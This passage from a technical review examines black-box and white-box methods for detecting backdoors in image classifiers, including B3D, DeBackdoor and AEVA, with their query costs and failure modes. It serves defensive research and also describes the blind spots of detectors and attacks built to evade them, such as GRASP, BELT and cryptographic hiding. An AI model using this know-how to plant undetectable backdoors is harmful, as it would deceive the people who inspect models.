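For patches, BEAGLE uses the mask formula. For other triggers, it computes each new pixel value as a weighted sum of the original pixel and its eight neighbours, plus a constant. A simple filter needs weight only on the original pixel, while a warp also needs weight on the neighbours. Every position has its own weights, so a 32-by-32 colour image has 30,720 adjustable numbers.

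In one example, the system analysed 20 models whose triggers were solid-coloured polygons. The recovered patches averaged 1,317 pixels, so the resulting scanner penalised any mask smaller than about 1,033 pixels or larger than about 1,600.

The analyst can't just reuse the recovered triggers, because each attacked model has its own version. Applying recovered warps to new models gave 58% accuracy, compared with 95% for a scanner built from the same kind of sample. BEAGLE can also improve existing scanners. In a CIFAR-10 warp test, ABS, which looks for neurons that a backdoor has compromised, correctly classified 58% of models on its own and 93% with BEAGLE's additions.

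The approach requires examples of the kind of attack it is meant to detect. A scanner built from examples of patch attacks detected none of 20 models backdoored with warping triggers, and one built from examples of filter attacks detected two. Popovic and colleagues' templates also fix the form of the trigger in advance, but they don't require captured samples.

### Reading the model's activations

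Neural Cleanse needs only the model's outputs and their gradients. UNICORN also combines two images' activations partway through the network, and BTI-DBF runs the final layers on masked features. Neither method works without access to those layers. BEAGLE's penalties apply to the input, so Neural Cleanse still needs only outputs and gradients when they are added, while adding them to ABS requires access to activations because ABS itself uses them.

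Searching beyond small patches doesn't always require internal access. Jindal and colleagues used only gradients to find faint noise that covers the whole image. Their method identified target labels with an average F1 score of 0.92, compared with 0.06 for Neural Cleanse. F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly flagged labels, and its maximum is 1. However, the method adds the same noise to every image, so it can't represent a warp exactly.

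Methods that read activations also assume that the backdoor leaves a distinct trace in them. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) measured the traces of ten attacks across four image datasets. Warping and quantisation triggers barely changed the images but often left evidence in the activations or weights. Attacks designed to make the network represent triggered and clean images similarly left much smaller traces in the activations.

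Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that BTI-DBF partly relies on this separation. They used it to repair a model backdoored with one such attack, and the trigger's success rate fell from 81.46% to 1.85%. However, *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that BTI-DBF failed to recover a dense pattern spread over the whole image. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Koffas and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that evades five model detectors, including Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BTI-DBF.

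### Missing an ordinary patch

A method that can find a warp can still miss a plain patch. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested the original BTI-DBF on CIFAR-10 models with one common architecture. It flagged only 5 of 20 models with a patch trigger and none of 20 with blended noise, while Neural Cleanse flagged all 40.

They traced the failure to the first step of BTI-DBF, which doesn't limit the size of the feature mask, so the mask can grow until it selects nearly all the features. The remainder is then close to zero, and the model can only guess from it. A uniform guess among ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.30, so the remainder appears to lead to wrong predictions even though the search has isolated no backdoor features. For one patched model, the mask reached a size of 8,054 out of a possible 8,192.

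Adding a size penalty to the mask, like the one in Neural Cleanse, largely fixed the problem. The repaired version flagged 18 of the 20 patched models and all 20 blended ones.

These results are hard to reconcile with the 100% that Xu, Huang and colleagues reported for both triggers. One group counted correctly identified targets in models known to have backdoors, while the other counted flagged models. The groups also used different patch sizes and blending strengths.

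Xu, Liu and colleagues then proposed BAN, a detector that alters the model's weights instead of its input. It changes each neuron's weights by up to 30% to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. In a backdoored model, the wrong predictions tend to be the target label. BAN then applies a feature mask like the repaired BTI-DBF's to strengthen this effect, and flags the model if the wrong predictions concentrate on one label. It needs 1% of the training data, or 500 images for CIFAR-10. Because BAN doesn't learn an input perturbation, it gives the inspector no trigger to test.

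The researchers compared the detectors on three architectures, with 20 models per architecture for each condition. Each cell below gives the number of models flagged out of 60:

| Condition | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN | Repaired BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Patch | 56 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blended noise | 59 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Warp | 34 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| Sample-specific | 0 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
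| Quantisation | 9 | 40 | 50 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse detected backdoors triggered by blended noise, even though the full trigger has a large mask. A small part of the noise may be enough to activate the backdoor.

Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the newer inverters miss patches because a patch leaves fainter traces in the activations than a warp does. Tajalli and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, with large traces for patches and blends but mixed results for warps and quantisation. The explanation remains unsettled because Tajalli and colleagues measured how well triggered and clean images separate, while Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how strongly the leftover features mislead the model.

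### False alarms in a wider search

After Xu, Liu and colleagues adjusted its settings, UNICORN found many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but it also flagged a third of the clean models. With the default settings, it found a working "trigger" in every clean model they tried. A search with this much freedom can find natural triggers or construct a change that would fool any classifier.

BEAGLE's flexible transformation has the same side effect. In the CIFAR-10 warp test, the triggers that ABS recovered from clean models succeeded 20% of the time on average. With BEAGLE's additions, they succeeded 80% of the time, close to the 94% for backdoored models. ABS uses a threshold of 88% to flag a model, and one of the 30 clean models exceeded it.

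A narrower search raises fewer false alarms but misses more backdoors. When Cheng and colleagues added BEAGLE's learned limits on patches to Neural Cleanse, false alarms fell from 85 to 21 among 552 clean models, while missed backdoors rose from 7 to 16 among 92 models with polygon triggers.

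## Searching with confidence scores alone

Neural Cleanse and its successors need the suspect model's gradients, so a client who can only query the model through an online service can't use them. If the service returns probabilities, the client can still compare how well trial patches work and use those comparisons to guide a search.

### DeepInspect and the gradients it still needs

In 2019, Chen and colleagues presented DeepInspect as the first black-box detector of backdoors. They assume that the inspector has no clean images and knows only the size of the input, the number of classes and the model's confidence scores. They also suggest that a third party could run the method as a service with nothing more than API access. It has three steps:

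1. Model inversion creates substitute images. For each label t, gradient descent adjusts an image x to minimise 1 − P(t | x), with an optional extra term for anything the inspector knows about real inputs.
2. A generator, which is a second neural network, learns to produce triggers. It takes random noise z and a label t and returns a change G(z, t), which the inspector adds to the substitute images. Training continues until at least 95% of the altered images receive the label t, with a penalty on changes larger than a chosen limit.
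3. A statistical test compares the trigger sizes. It resembles the anomaly index of Neural Cleanse, but it measures the normal spread only from labels whose triggers are smaller than the median. The cut-off is again 2.

DeepInspect uses a single generator for all labels, which saves time when there are many. It was 9.7 times as fast as Neural Cleanse on face recognisers with 2,622 labels, but somewhat slower on models with 10 and 43 labels.

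The five backdoored models that Chen and colleagues tested scored between 3.15 and 6.91, while the clean versions scored below 2. On traffic signs, they also varied the trigger size and gave DeepInspect and Neural Cleanse the same substitute images. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor at three sizes, while DeepInspect detected it at every size. When the attacker's trigger made the model assign digits one of several labels at random, DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three or five labels but missed it with seven.

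The trouble is the second step. To improve the generator, the inspector must know how a small change in its weights w would affect the loss L, and by the chain rule

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂x′ · ∂G/∂w

where x′ is the altered image. The factor ∂L/∂x′ is the gradient of the suspect model's output with respect to its input, which is exactly what Neural Cleanse needs. Dong and colleagues therefore object that DeepInspect is "black-box" only in doing without clean data. Guo and colleagues make the same objection, pointing out that training the generator takes the model's parameters.

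Chen and colleagues argue that their trigger recovery needs no information about the model's internals. It is true that nobody has to interpret a weight, but nobody has to in Neural Cleanse either, and they criticise that method for requiring white-box access.­

### Estimating the gradient from random trials

In 2021, Dong and colleagues presented B3D, a method that estimates the gradient from scores alone. It uses the same objective as Neural Cleanse. For a candidate label, the loss F(m, p) is the cross-entropy on patched images plus λ times the size of the mask. An inspector with score access can compute F for any patch by pasting it onto clean images, sending them to the model and reading the probabilities.

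B3D does not adjust one mask and one pattern directly. It adjusts the odds from which it draws them. Each pixel of the mask has an adjustable number θ, and the pixel is 1 with probability

q = g(θ) = ½(tanh θ + 1)

and 0 otherwise, which is a Bernoulli distribution. Each colour value of the pattern comes from a normal distribution with an adjustable centre and a standard deviation σ of 0.1, and the function g then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The search minimises J, the average of F over all the patches these distributions could produce. A mask of zeros and ones can only jump from one state to another, but its odds can shift gradually, so J has a slope even where F has none.

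To find that slope, write π(m) for the probability of drawing the mask m and hold the pattern fixed. Then J is the sum of F(m) · π(m) over all masks. Changing θ alters only the probabilities, and since the slope of log π is the slope of π divided by π,

∇J = Σ F(m) · ∇π(m) = Σ π(m) · F(m) · ∇log π(m)

The right-hand side is an average over random draws, so the inspector can estimate it by sampling masks. It contains F itself but no derivative of F. What remains is the slope of log π, which for a single pixel takes three lines:

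1. The log-probability of the pixel's value m is m · log q + (1 − m) · log(1 − q), and its derivative with respect to q is (m − q) ÷ (q(1 − q)).
2. The derivative of q with respect to θ is ½(1 − tanh²θ), which equals 2q(1 − q).
3. Multiplying the two cancels q(1 − q) and leaves 2(m − q), or 2(m − g(θ)).

With k sampled masks, the estimate for each pixel is therefore

slope for θ ≈ (1/k) · Σ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − g(θ))

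Suppose a pixel has q = 0.2 and the loss averages 1.0 when the patch covers the pixel and 1.5 when it doesn't. Draws that cover the pixel get a weight of 1.6, and the others get −0.4. The estimate averages 0.2 × 1.6 × 1.0 − 0.8 × 0.4 × 1.5, or −0.16. The slope is negative, so gradient descent raises θ and the pixel becomes more likely to join the patch.

B3D optimises the pattern similarly. It adds random noise εⱼ to the centres, measures the loss F each time, and averages F · εⱼ ÷ σ over the k trials. The centres move towards noise that lowers the loss. Adam then updates both sets of numbers, as in Neural Cleanse.

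B3D adapts natural evolution strategies, an older technique that would also divide the mask estimate by 4q(1 − q). Dong and colleagues omit this division because q approaches 0 or 1 as the search settles, and dividing by a number close to zero would make the steps erratic.

### What the estimate costs

Dong and colleagues set k to 50. Each step tries 50 masks with the pattern held fixed and 50 patterns with the mask held fixed, so it computes the loss 100 times. Each loss computation sends a batch of patched images to the model. With B images per batch, T steps per class and C classes, the search takes 100·B queries per step, 100·B·T per class and 100·B·T·C per model.

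B3D runs until the search converges, so T varies. For a sense of scale, take 32 images per batch and 1,000 steps, both invented figures:

| Unit of work | Queries |
|---|---|
| One step | 3,200 |
| One class | 3.2 million |
| A model with 10 classes | 32 million |
| A model with 43 classes | 137.6 million |

If a vendor charged a dollar per thousand queries, checking the ten-class model would cost $32,000. An inspector with gradient access would need only 32 forward and 32 backward passes per step. Fewer trials would reduce the bill but make the estimate noisier, because each loss reflects the combined effect of changing all the pixels at once. Dong and colleagues found similar results for any k between 20 and 100, so an inspector could save some money by choosing a lower k in that range.

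### How close B3D comes to gradient access

Dong and colleagues tested 572 models, a quarter of them clean. The triggers were squares of one to three pixels a side on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, and 15-by-15 patterns on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The comparison included TABOR, a gradient method that adds further penalties to the Neural Cleanse objective. B3D-SS is the variant that makes its own images. These are the shares of models that each method classified correctly:

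| Method | Access | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Gradients | 95.0% | 100% | 96.0% |
| TABOR | Gradients | 95.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| B3D | Scores | 97.5% | 100% | 96.0% |
| B3D-SS | Scores | 97.5% | 100% | 95.5% |

On CIFAR-10, B3D classified five more of the 200 models correctly than Neural Cleanse did, because it raised fewer false alarms. B3D wrongly flagged two of the 50 clean models, compared with eight for Neural Cleanse, but it missed three backdoors, compared with two. With a different network architecture, Neural Cleanse did better, scoring 98.5% to B3D's 97.0%. Overall, estimated gradients seem to have worked about as well as exact ones on small patches.

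Dong and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the continuous mask in Neural Cleanse, which can spread a very faint patch over a large area and still have a small total size. For one clean model, Neural Cleanse produced a mask of size 20.48 for one label and masks between 30.10 and 44.82 for the rest. B3D samples masks of zeros and ones, so the values in its final masks tend to be close to zero or one. Its smallest mask for the same model was 31.59, and the others ranged from 35.01 to 56.29.

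Dong and colleagues found that the anomaly index performed poorly in some cases, especially with few classes, so they also based the verdict on a check for masks smaller than a quarter of the median. They added the same check to Neural Cleanse, so its figures here are not those of the original method.

Identifying the target label was harder than detecting a backdoor. On traffic-sign models with a one-pixel trigger, B3D always found the true target but also flagged at least one other label in 33 of 43 models. Neural Cleanse did so in 29. Some of the extra labels may be real targets, because Dong and colleagues examined a CIFAR-10 model with an extra flagged label and concluded that it had a second backdoor, which they think the poisoning created as a side effect.

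An inspector with score access can't retrain the model to remove a backdoor, but can still use the recovered trigger to filter inputs. Dong and colleagues paste it onto each incoming image and compare the model's predictions before and after. The prediction changes sharply for a clean image but stays much the same for an image that already carries the attacker's trigger. This comparison separated clean from triggered inputs with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all three datasets.

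### Making images from scores

B3D-SS starts by assigning 100 random images to each class. It then adds random noise to each image, measures how the probability of the assigned class changes, and moves the image in the direction that raises that probability. This serves the same purpose as DeepInspect's model inversion but doesn't need gradients.

The images have to be spread evenly over the classes. If the model already classified most of them as "stop", an almost empty patch would be enough to reach that label, and "stop" would look like a target whether or not the model had a backdoor.

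Random starting points worked for the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, but not for the much larger ImageNet pictures. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues instead started from 1,000 pictures made by BigGAN, a pretrained image generator. Someone inspecting a medical classifier would need a comparable generator for medical images, which is much like needing data.

The synthetic images barely worsened detection, but they made the target label harder to identify. B3D-SS flagged other labels along with the true one in 52 of 150 backdoored models with the second architecture, compared with 28 for B3D.

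### Templates and a smoothed success rate

B3D uses the mask formula, so it has the same blind spot for warps as Neural Cleanse. Even its test of "blended" triggers used a faint 3-by-3 patch. Popovic and colleagues addressed this with DeBackdoor, which they presented at a security conference in 2025. It needs score access and a few clean images, and the inspector supplies a template for each kind of trigger to look for. The template determines what the search can vary:

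- For a patch, the search varies the position, size and colours.
- For a blend, it varies a pattern over the whole image and its strength at each pixel.
- For a warp of the WaNet type, it varies a small grid of displacements, which the template enlarges and smooths to cover the image.

The warp template keeps the search small. A grid with k points per side has 2k² numbers, one horizontal and one vertical shift per point. Popovic and colleagues try values of k from 3 to 6, so there are between 18 and 72 numbers to find, compared with 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour pattern.

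The quantity to maximise is the attack success rate, but it moves only when a prediction flips. It stays the same in the earlier stop-sign example, where a patch raises the probability of "speed limit" from 0.02 to 0.05. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, the continuous attack success rate or cASR:

cASR = (1/b) · Σ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−λ·δ(x)))

Here b is the number of clean images, and δ(x) is the target label's score on the triggered image minus the highest score among the other labels. A very large λ turns each term into 0 or 1, so cASR becomes the ordinary success rate, while λ = 0 makes every term 0.5. Popovic and colleagues chose λ = 0.6 and report a correlation of 0.9998 between cASR and the ordinary rate.

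The definition of cASR doesn't match the reported values. It computes δ from probabilities, so δ lies between −1 and 1, and with λ = 0.6 cASR could only range from about 35% to 65%. The reported values run from 10.2% to 99.9%, so the experiments probably used the raw scores that a network computes before converting them to probabilities. This wouldn't change the access the method needs, because the difference between two raw scores equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. With raw scores, the patch in the stop-sign example raises the image's term from about 0.09 to 0.15, so the search can detect the progress.

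### Simulated annealing

DeBackdoor searches for a trigger by simulated annealing, without estimating a gradient. It starts from a random trigger and makes one random change at a time, such as altering a pixel of the patch or moving the patch. The search keeps any change that raises cASR. It may also keep a change that doesn't, with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0. Accepting some bad changes early on lets the search escape from a mediocre trigger that no single change would improve.

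The search runs separately for each target label, with 32 clean images and 10,000 steps for patches and blends. If the inspector stores the current trigger's score, each step takes 32 queries, or 320,000 per label and 3.2 million for a ten-class model. One B3D step with the same 32 images uses as many queries as 100 annealing steps. For warps and learned noise, 1,000 steps were enough. On one Nvidia V100 card, the patch search took about 66 seconds per label for a CIFAR-10 model.

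DeBackdoor flags a model if any label's trigger reaches a cASR above 95%. It doesn't compare labels with one another, so it can also handle all-to-all backdoors, in which many labels have working triggers and none stands out. For these, the search uses clean images from a single source class at a time.

### Warps and learned noise

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on two attacks that change every image differently. WaNet warps the image, while LIRA trains a network to add faint noise suited to each one. DeBackdoor reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the all-to-one and all-to-all versions of both attacks, on all three datasets tested.

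On WaNet, B3D did better than chance only on handwritten digits. AEVA, which looks for a sharp peak in noise estimated from labels, was close to chance throughout. Both did better on LIRA, where the poisoned training also leaves fixed noise patterns that work on many images.

Much of the gap on WaNet comes from the prior information about the trigger built into each method. DeBackdoor searched for warps made with WaNet's own procedure on grids of 3 to 6 points per side, the same sizes used in the attacked models. B3D and AEVA searched for patches. An inspector who knows how the attacker makes warps can therefore find one with 1,000 random changes, but the result provides little evidence about warps made another way.

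LIRA is a better test of how DeBackdoor handles a trigger that fits none of its templates, because LIRA uses a network to generate new noise for each image. DeBackdoor used its blend template with a tighter limit to search for a single faint pattern. The search succeeded because LIRA's training had left fixed patterns. In another test, the trigger was a green meadow behind a ram. None of the templates describes a meadow, but DeBackdoor detected every backdoored model with no false alarms, possibly for a similar reason. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoored models.

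### A trigger that exists but stays hidden

Popovic and colleagues base DeBackdoor on the premise that a backdoored model must have a trigger with a high success rate. This is nearly true by definition, at least for attackers who want their trigger to work reliably. But the search covers only triggers that the templates can express. Popovic and colleagues compare DeBackdoor to antivirus software and accept that it may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a template for it.

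DeBackdoor can miss a backdoor even when it has a template for that type of trigger. Among traffic-sign models with source-specific backdoors, it detected 76% of those with blended triggers and 74% of those with filters, both of which it had templates for. Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing reaches the best solution if it runs for enough steps, but nobody knows whether 10,000 steps is enough for a given model.

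A result by Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, indicates how much the search relies on guidance from the scores. Suppose an inspector draws candidate triggers at random and a share ρ of them work. To include a working one with high probability, it is enough to draw about

(1/ρ) · ln(2/δ)

candidates, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. If only one of the 55 million or so black-and-white stickers counted earlier worked, a 5% chance of failure would call for some 200 million draws, each tested on several images. If no template fits, ρ is zero and no number of draws will do.

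DeBackdoor needs only 10,000 trials per label because a nearly correct trigger usually raises the target label's score a little, which guides the search. An attacker can try to remove this guidance. Hwang and Seok describe two attacks, GRASP and BELT, that keep the planted trigger effective while making similar triggers less effective. DeBackdoor's tests included neither attack. Hwang and Seok also point to cryptographic constructions that hide a backdoor from any inspector with realistic computing power, so no practical search will find the trigger even though it exists.

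### A perfect AUROC with a failing threshold

An AUROC of 1.00 means that every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. It doesn't mean that the scores fell on the right sides of 95%. These are the average cASR values, in per cent, of the best triggers found:

| Template and models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, clean | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
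| Warp, WaNet all-to-one | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Warp, WaNet all-to-all | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Faint noise, clean | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| Faint noise, LIRA all-to-one | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Faint noise, LIRA all-to-all | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

DeBackdoor's standard threshold of 95% works well for WaNet but misses some LIRA models. On CIFAR-10, the average score for all-to-one LIRA is 75.0, so at least a fifth of the models must have scored below 95%, and DeBackdoor would have passed them as clean. By the same reasoning, it would have missed more than a third of the all-to-all LIRA models on traffic signs.

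Popovic and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a lower threshold when a template only approximates the attack. In their data, a threshold of 40% for the faint-noise template would separate the averages well. They could choose that threshold because they had scores from many clean and backdoored models, but the inspector in their scenario has only the suspect model. The threshold also depends on how large a trigger the search allows, because a large enough patch works on clean models too, as happened with handwritten digits. Comparing labels within the suspect model would remove the need for other models, but this is the outlier test again, which fails when an all-to-all backdoor gives every label a working trigger.

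## Searching with predicted labels alone

Some services return only the name of the predicted class. An inspector can still measure how well a given trigger works by pasting it onto clean images and counting the returned labels, but finding a trigger worth testing is harder.

### Far from a decision boundary

Predicted labels don't reveal the small gains in probability that guide B3D and DeBackdoor, except close to a decision boundary, where the prediction switches from one class to another. There, a tiny random change flips the label about half the time, and the changes that flip it tend to point across the boundary. Guo and colleagues point out that to estimate the Neural Cleanse gradient this way, the inspector would need every patched image to lie near the boundary of the candidate label. Few patched images lie that close until the patch nearly works.

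The inspector can bring any single image to the boundary by blending it with a picture of the target class. But each image needs its own blend, which makes it hard to evaluate one patch across all of them. AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis), by Guo and colleagues, computes a separate perturbation for each image instead of a shared patch, then checks whether the perturbations concentrate on a few pixels.

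### Replacing the patch with a perturbation

AEVA starts from the Neural Cleanse objective and rewrites the patched image as

(1 − m) · x + m · p = x + μ − m · x, where μ = m · p

The perturbation μ is the same for every image. The last term, m · x, removes the pixels under the patch, so it depends on the image. Guo and colleagues show that leaving it out changes the loss by at most a constant C times the size of the mask, provided that the loss has a limited slope. The size of the mask equals the number of non-zero values in μ, as long as no pixel of the trigger is black. This gives an upper bound:

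patch loss ≤ average loss on (x + μ) + C · (number of non-zero values in μ)

The right-hand side is the objective for a sparse adversarial perturbation, a change that pushes images to a chosen label while touching few pixels. Minimising a count of pixels is computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues use the sum of absolute values instead:

minimise loss(x + μ, t) + λ · Σ|μ|

The bound only weakly justifies this search. C may be very large in a deep network, which would make the bound loose. The sum of absolute values can also be smaller than the count it replaces, so the inequality may no longer hold. Clean models also have adversarial perturbations, so the evidence for a backdoor has to come from a perturbation's shape rather than its existence.

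### Estimating a gradient from labels

To find the perturbation for one image x and one candidate label t, the inspector needs the direction in which the probability of t rises fastest. AEVA estimates it in three steps:

1. Blend x with a clean image that the model already assigns to t. As the share of the second image grows from 0 to 1, the label switches to t at some point. Repeatedly halving the interval locates the switch, and ten halvings narrow it to about a thousandth.
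2. Add small random noise to the blended image 200 times, and record s = 1 if the model returns t and s = −1 if it returns anything else.
3. Average the noise patterns, weighting each by its recorded value minus the mean of all 200:

direction ≈ (1/200) · Σ (sⱼ − s̄) · noiseⱼ

Away from the boundary, all 200 values are the same, so every weight is zero and the estimate is zero. Near the boundary, noise that produces t gets a positive weight and other noise gets a negative one.

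Earlier work on adversarial attacks proved that the expected estimate points in the direction of the true gradient as the noise shrinks. A single estimate is much rougher. For a 32-by-32 colour image with a flat boundary, an estimate from 200 random trials has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the true gradient.

### Where the perturbation gathers

Guo and colleagues expect the perturbation for a backdoor's target label to concentrate on the trigger's pixels. They prove versions of this for two simple kinds of model.

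One lemma covers a linear model fitted by least squares to a mixture of clean and triggered images. As the number of triggered images grows without limit, the model's weights become concentrated entirely on the trigger's pixels. The gradient of a linear model's loss is always a multiple of its weights, so the perturbation is concentrated on the same pixels. But such a model does not use the rest of the image and would be useless on clean inputs, while an attacker needs to preserve clean accuracy. In the AEVA experiments, poisoned images made up only about 10% of the training data.

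The other lemma covers kernel regression, which predicts a label by averaging the labels of training images, weighted by their similarity to the input. It shows that the expected perturbation outside the trigger tends to zero, again as the number of triggered images grows without limit. This result is weaker because large positive and negative values can also average to zero. Guo and colleagues chose kernel models because infinitely wide neural networks behave like them, but they acknowledge that the lemma doesn't directly address deep networks.

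For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier whose trigger was a 4-by-4 square, and the attack succeeded 99.87% of the time. They computed perturbations for the target label and a clean label. Only the target label's perturbation had a sharp spike at the square.

### The largest of many peaks

AEVA measures the spike by scaling each perturbation so that its absolute values add up to 1 and taking the largest value, called the adversarial peak. A perturbation spread evenly over the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would have a peak of about 0.001, while one confined to the 16 pixels of the square would have a peak of at least 0.06.

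Individual images are not reliable enough for a verdict. In a sample of 1,000 perturbations, about 47% of the target label's peaks fell within the range of the clean labels' peaks. Guo and colleagues suggest that some images are naturally easy to push into another class, so their perturbations never need the trigger's pixels. AEVA therefore takes the largest peak over many images. If the images were independent, the chance that all k peaks fall within the clean range would be

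0.47ᵏ

This is about 0.01 for six images and 0.0005 for ten.

The introduction to Guo and colleagues' paper instead gives a chance of "around 60%" that a target-label peak exceeds every clean one. That would put 40% of the peaks within the clean range instead of 47%, and the chance that all ten images miss would be 0.0001. Both results are tiny, so the discrepancy matters less than the assumption that the images are independent. All the images go through the same model, and images of one class share many features, so if one fails to produce a spike, others probably will fail too. In the extreme case where all ten images behave identically, the chance of a miss stays at 47%.

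Taking a maximum also raises the scores of clean labels. Even with independent images, the largest of 40 new clean peaks has about a 4% chance of exceeding the largest of 1,000 earlier ones. Guo and colleagues also describe this study as white-box, so the overlap may differ when the gradients come from predicted labels.

For each candidate label, the full method takes the largest peak among 40 images from each source class and adds up these maxima to get a score. It then compares the labels' scores using the anomaly index, with a cut-off of 4 instead of Neural Cleanse's 2. Guo and colleagues chose this cut-off using a separate set of backdoored and clean models, which an inspector with a single suspect model would not have.

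### How well AEVA works

For each of three datasets, Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64 images. They counted a backdoored model as correctly classified only if AEVA flagged the true target and no other label:

| Models | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
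| 4-by-4 square | 86.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Faint 4-by-4 square | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 93.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Hidden pattern | 93.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Clean | 95.4% | 97.5% | 99.2% |

The worst result, 86.7%, is for ordinary squares on CIFAR-10. On those models AEVA had an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.976 for Neural Cleanse and 0.999 for the data-limited detector of Ren Wang and colleagues, both of which use gradients. On ordinary squares in Tiny ImageNet, AEVA had a higher AUROC than Neural Cleanse, 0.988 compared with 0.956. Losing access to scores and gradients therefore did not reduce accuracy much on these small triggers.

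This search needs many more queries. On a ten-class model, each label requires perturbations for 360 images, 40 from each of the other nine classes. At 200 queries per gradient estimate, one estimate for each of the 3,600 image-label pairs takes 720,000 queries, not counting the blending or any further steps. For the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the total is about 318 million. At the earlier rate of a dollar per thousand queries, one step would cost about $318,000.

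Using fewer source classes eliminates most of these queries. Guo and colleagues found that AEVA still detected most Tiny ImageNet backdoors with images from only eight classes, which would reduce the count to about 13 million queries per step. There is less room to reduce the number of images per class, because AEVA needed around 32 for its best results.

### Triggers that flatten the peak

AEVA looks for a concentrated perturbation, so detection gets harder as the perturbation spreads out. Guo and colleagues report that on Tiny ImageNet, AEVA remained effective for triggers smaller than 14 by 14 pixels, with an accuracy of at least 71.7%, but could not identify the target label for large triggers. A 14-by-14 square covers less than 5% of the image, but a perturbation spread evenly over its 196 pixels would have a peak of only 0.005.

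They argue that a large trigger is impractical for an attacker because people can easily see it. That is reasonable where someone looks at the images, but many classifiers process inputs that no person sees.

Planting several triggers for the same label also weakens the peak. AEVA's accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to 81.7% with two 4-by-4 squares in different places and to 48.3% with three. Guo and colleagues largely fixed this by summing the five largest values of each perturbation instead of taking only the largest. Accuracy rose to 93.3% with two squares and 88.3% with three, with no loss of accuracy on clean labels.

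The outlier test works poorly on backdoors with several target labels. On CIFAR-10, AEVA remained effective with fewer than three target labels, with an accuracy of at least 78.3%, but not with three or more. When there are more target labels, too many labels have high scores for any of them to stand out. Neural Cleanse fails for the same reason.

A trigger that spreads a faint pattern over the whole image can also evade AEVA, but a simpler test may detect it. Guo and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models to respond to random patterns blended over the entire image at 10% strength. They then added random noise of at most 0.025, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, to clean images. The noise changed the prediction for 67.8% of the images, compared with 0.2% in clean models. An inspector who sees only predicted labels could run this check with a few hundred queries. The check is of little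 use for small triggers, since noise changed only 1.41% of predictions when the trigger was a faint 4-by-4 square.

### Treating a trigger as a rare event

An inspector can also search without estimating a gradient. *REStore* (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) uses importance splitting, which simulates a rare event by breaking it into a series of more likely stages.

If one random patch in a million works as a trigger, finding one by random testing would take about a million attempts. With importance splitting, the inspector could start with 1,000 random patches, keep the best 100, make ten copies of each, change every copy slightly and repeat. Six rounds would reach patches as rare as one in a million with only about 6,000 evaluations. Multiplying the proportions kept in each round also gives an estimate of how rare a working patch is.

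The technique needs a way to rank patches that don't yet work. When the model returns scores, the inspector can rank patches by the target label's probability. With only labels, the inspector could use the share of clean images that switch to the target label, but this share is zero for most random patches. The search can start improving patches only once it finds one that flips at least a few images, perhaps ones that already lie close to the decision boundary.

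REStore works with raw scores, probabilities or the predicted label, and needs no additional models. Le Roux and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a face dataset. They also use the recovered trigger to clean incoming images before the model classifies them. In the conference talk *Backdoors in Artificial Intelligence*, Kallas (2025) reported that REStore had a true-positive rate above 95% and a false-positive rate below 3%, and took about 50 seconds per model. Kallas did not break these figures down by type of output, so they don't show how well the method works with labels alone.

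### How many queries random search needs

A better method might need fewer queries than AEVA and REStore, so Hwang and Seok study the limits that apply to any method with label access. They define the task as functional recovery: finding any trigger, not necessarily the one the attacker planted, whose attack success rate reaches a threshold τ. This is a sensible goal for an inspector because triggers recovered by optimisation often differ from the original and still work.

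Their baseline is random search. The inspector draws L candidate triggers at random, tests each on r fresh images, and returns one whose measured success rate is at least τ. Two things can go wrong. All the candidates may be bad, or the measurements may put a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. Hwang and Seok bound the total risk by

chance of failure ≤ (1 − ρ)ᴸ + 2L · e^(−2rη²)

Here ρ is the share of candidates that work, and η is the smallest distance between any candidate's true success rate and τ. If τ is 80% and η is 0.1, no candidate may have a true success rate between 70% and 90%.

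For an example, take ρ = 0.01, η = 0.1 and an acceptable failure risk δ of 0.05. Giving half of the risk to each term leads to these numbers:

1. The number of candidates is (1/ρ) · ln(2/δ) = 100 · ln 40 = 368.9, rounded up to 369. The chance that none of them works is then about 2.5%.
2. The number of images per candidate is (1/(2η²)) · ln(4L/δ) = 50 · ln 29,520 = 514.6, rounded up to 515. The bound on measurement errors is then also about 2.5%.
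3. The total is 369 × 515 = 190,035 queries.

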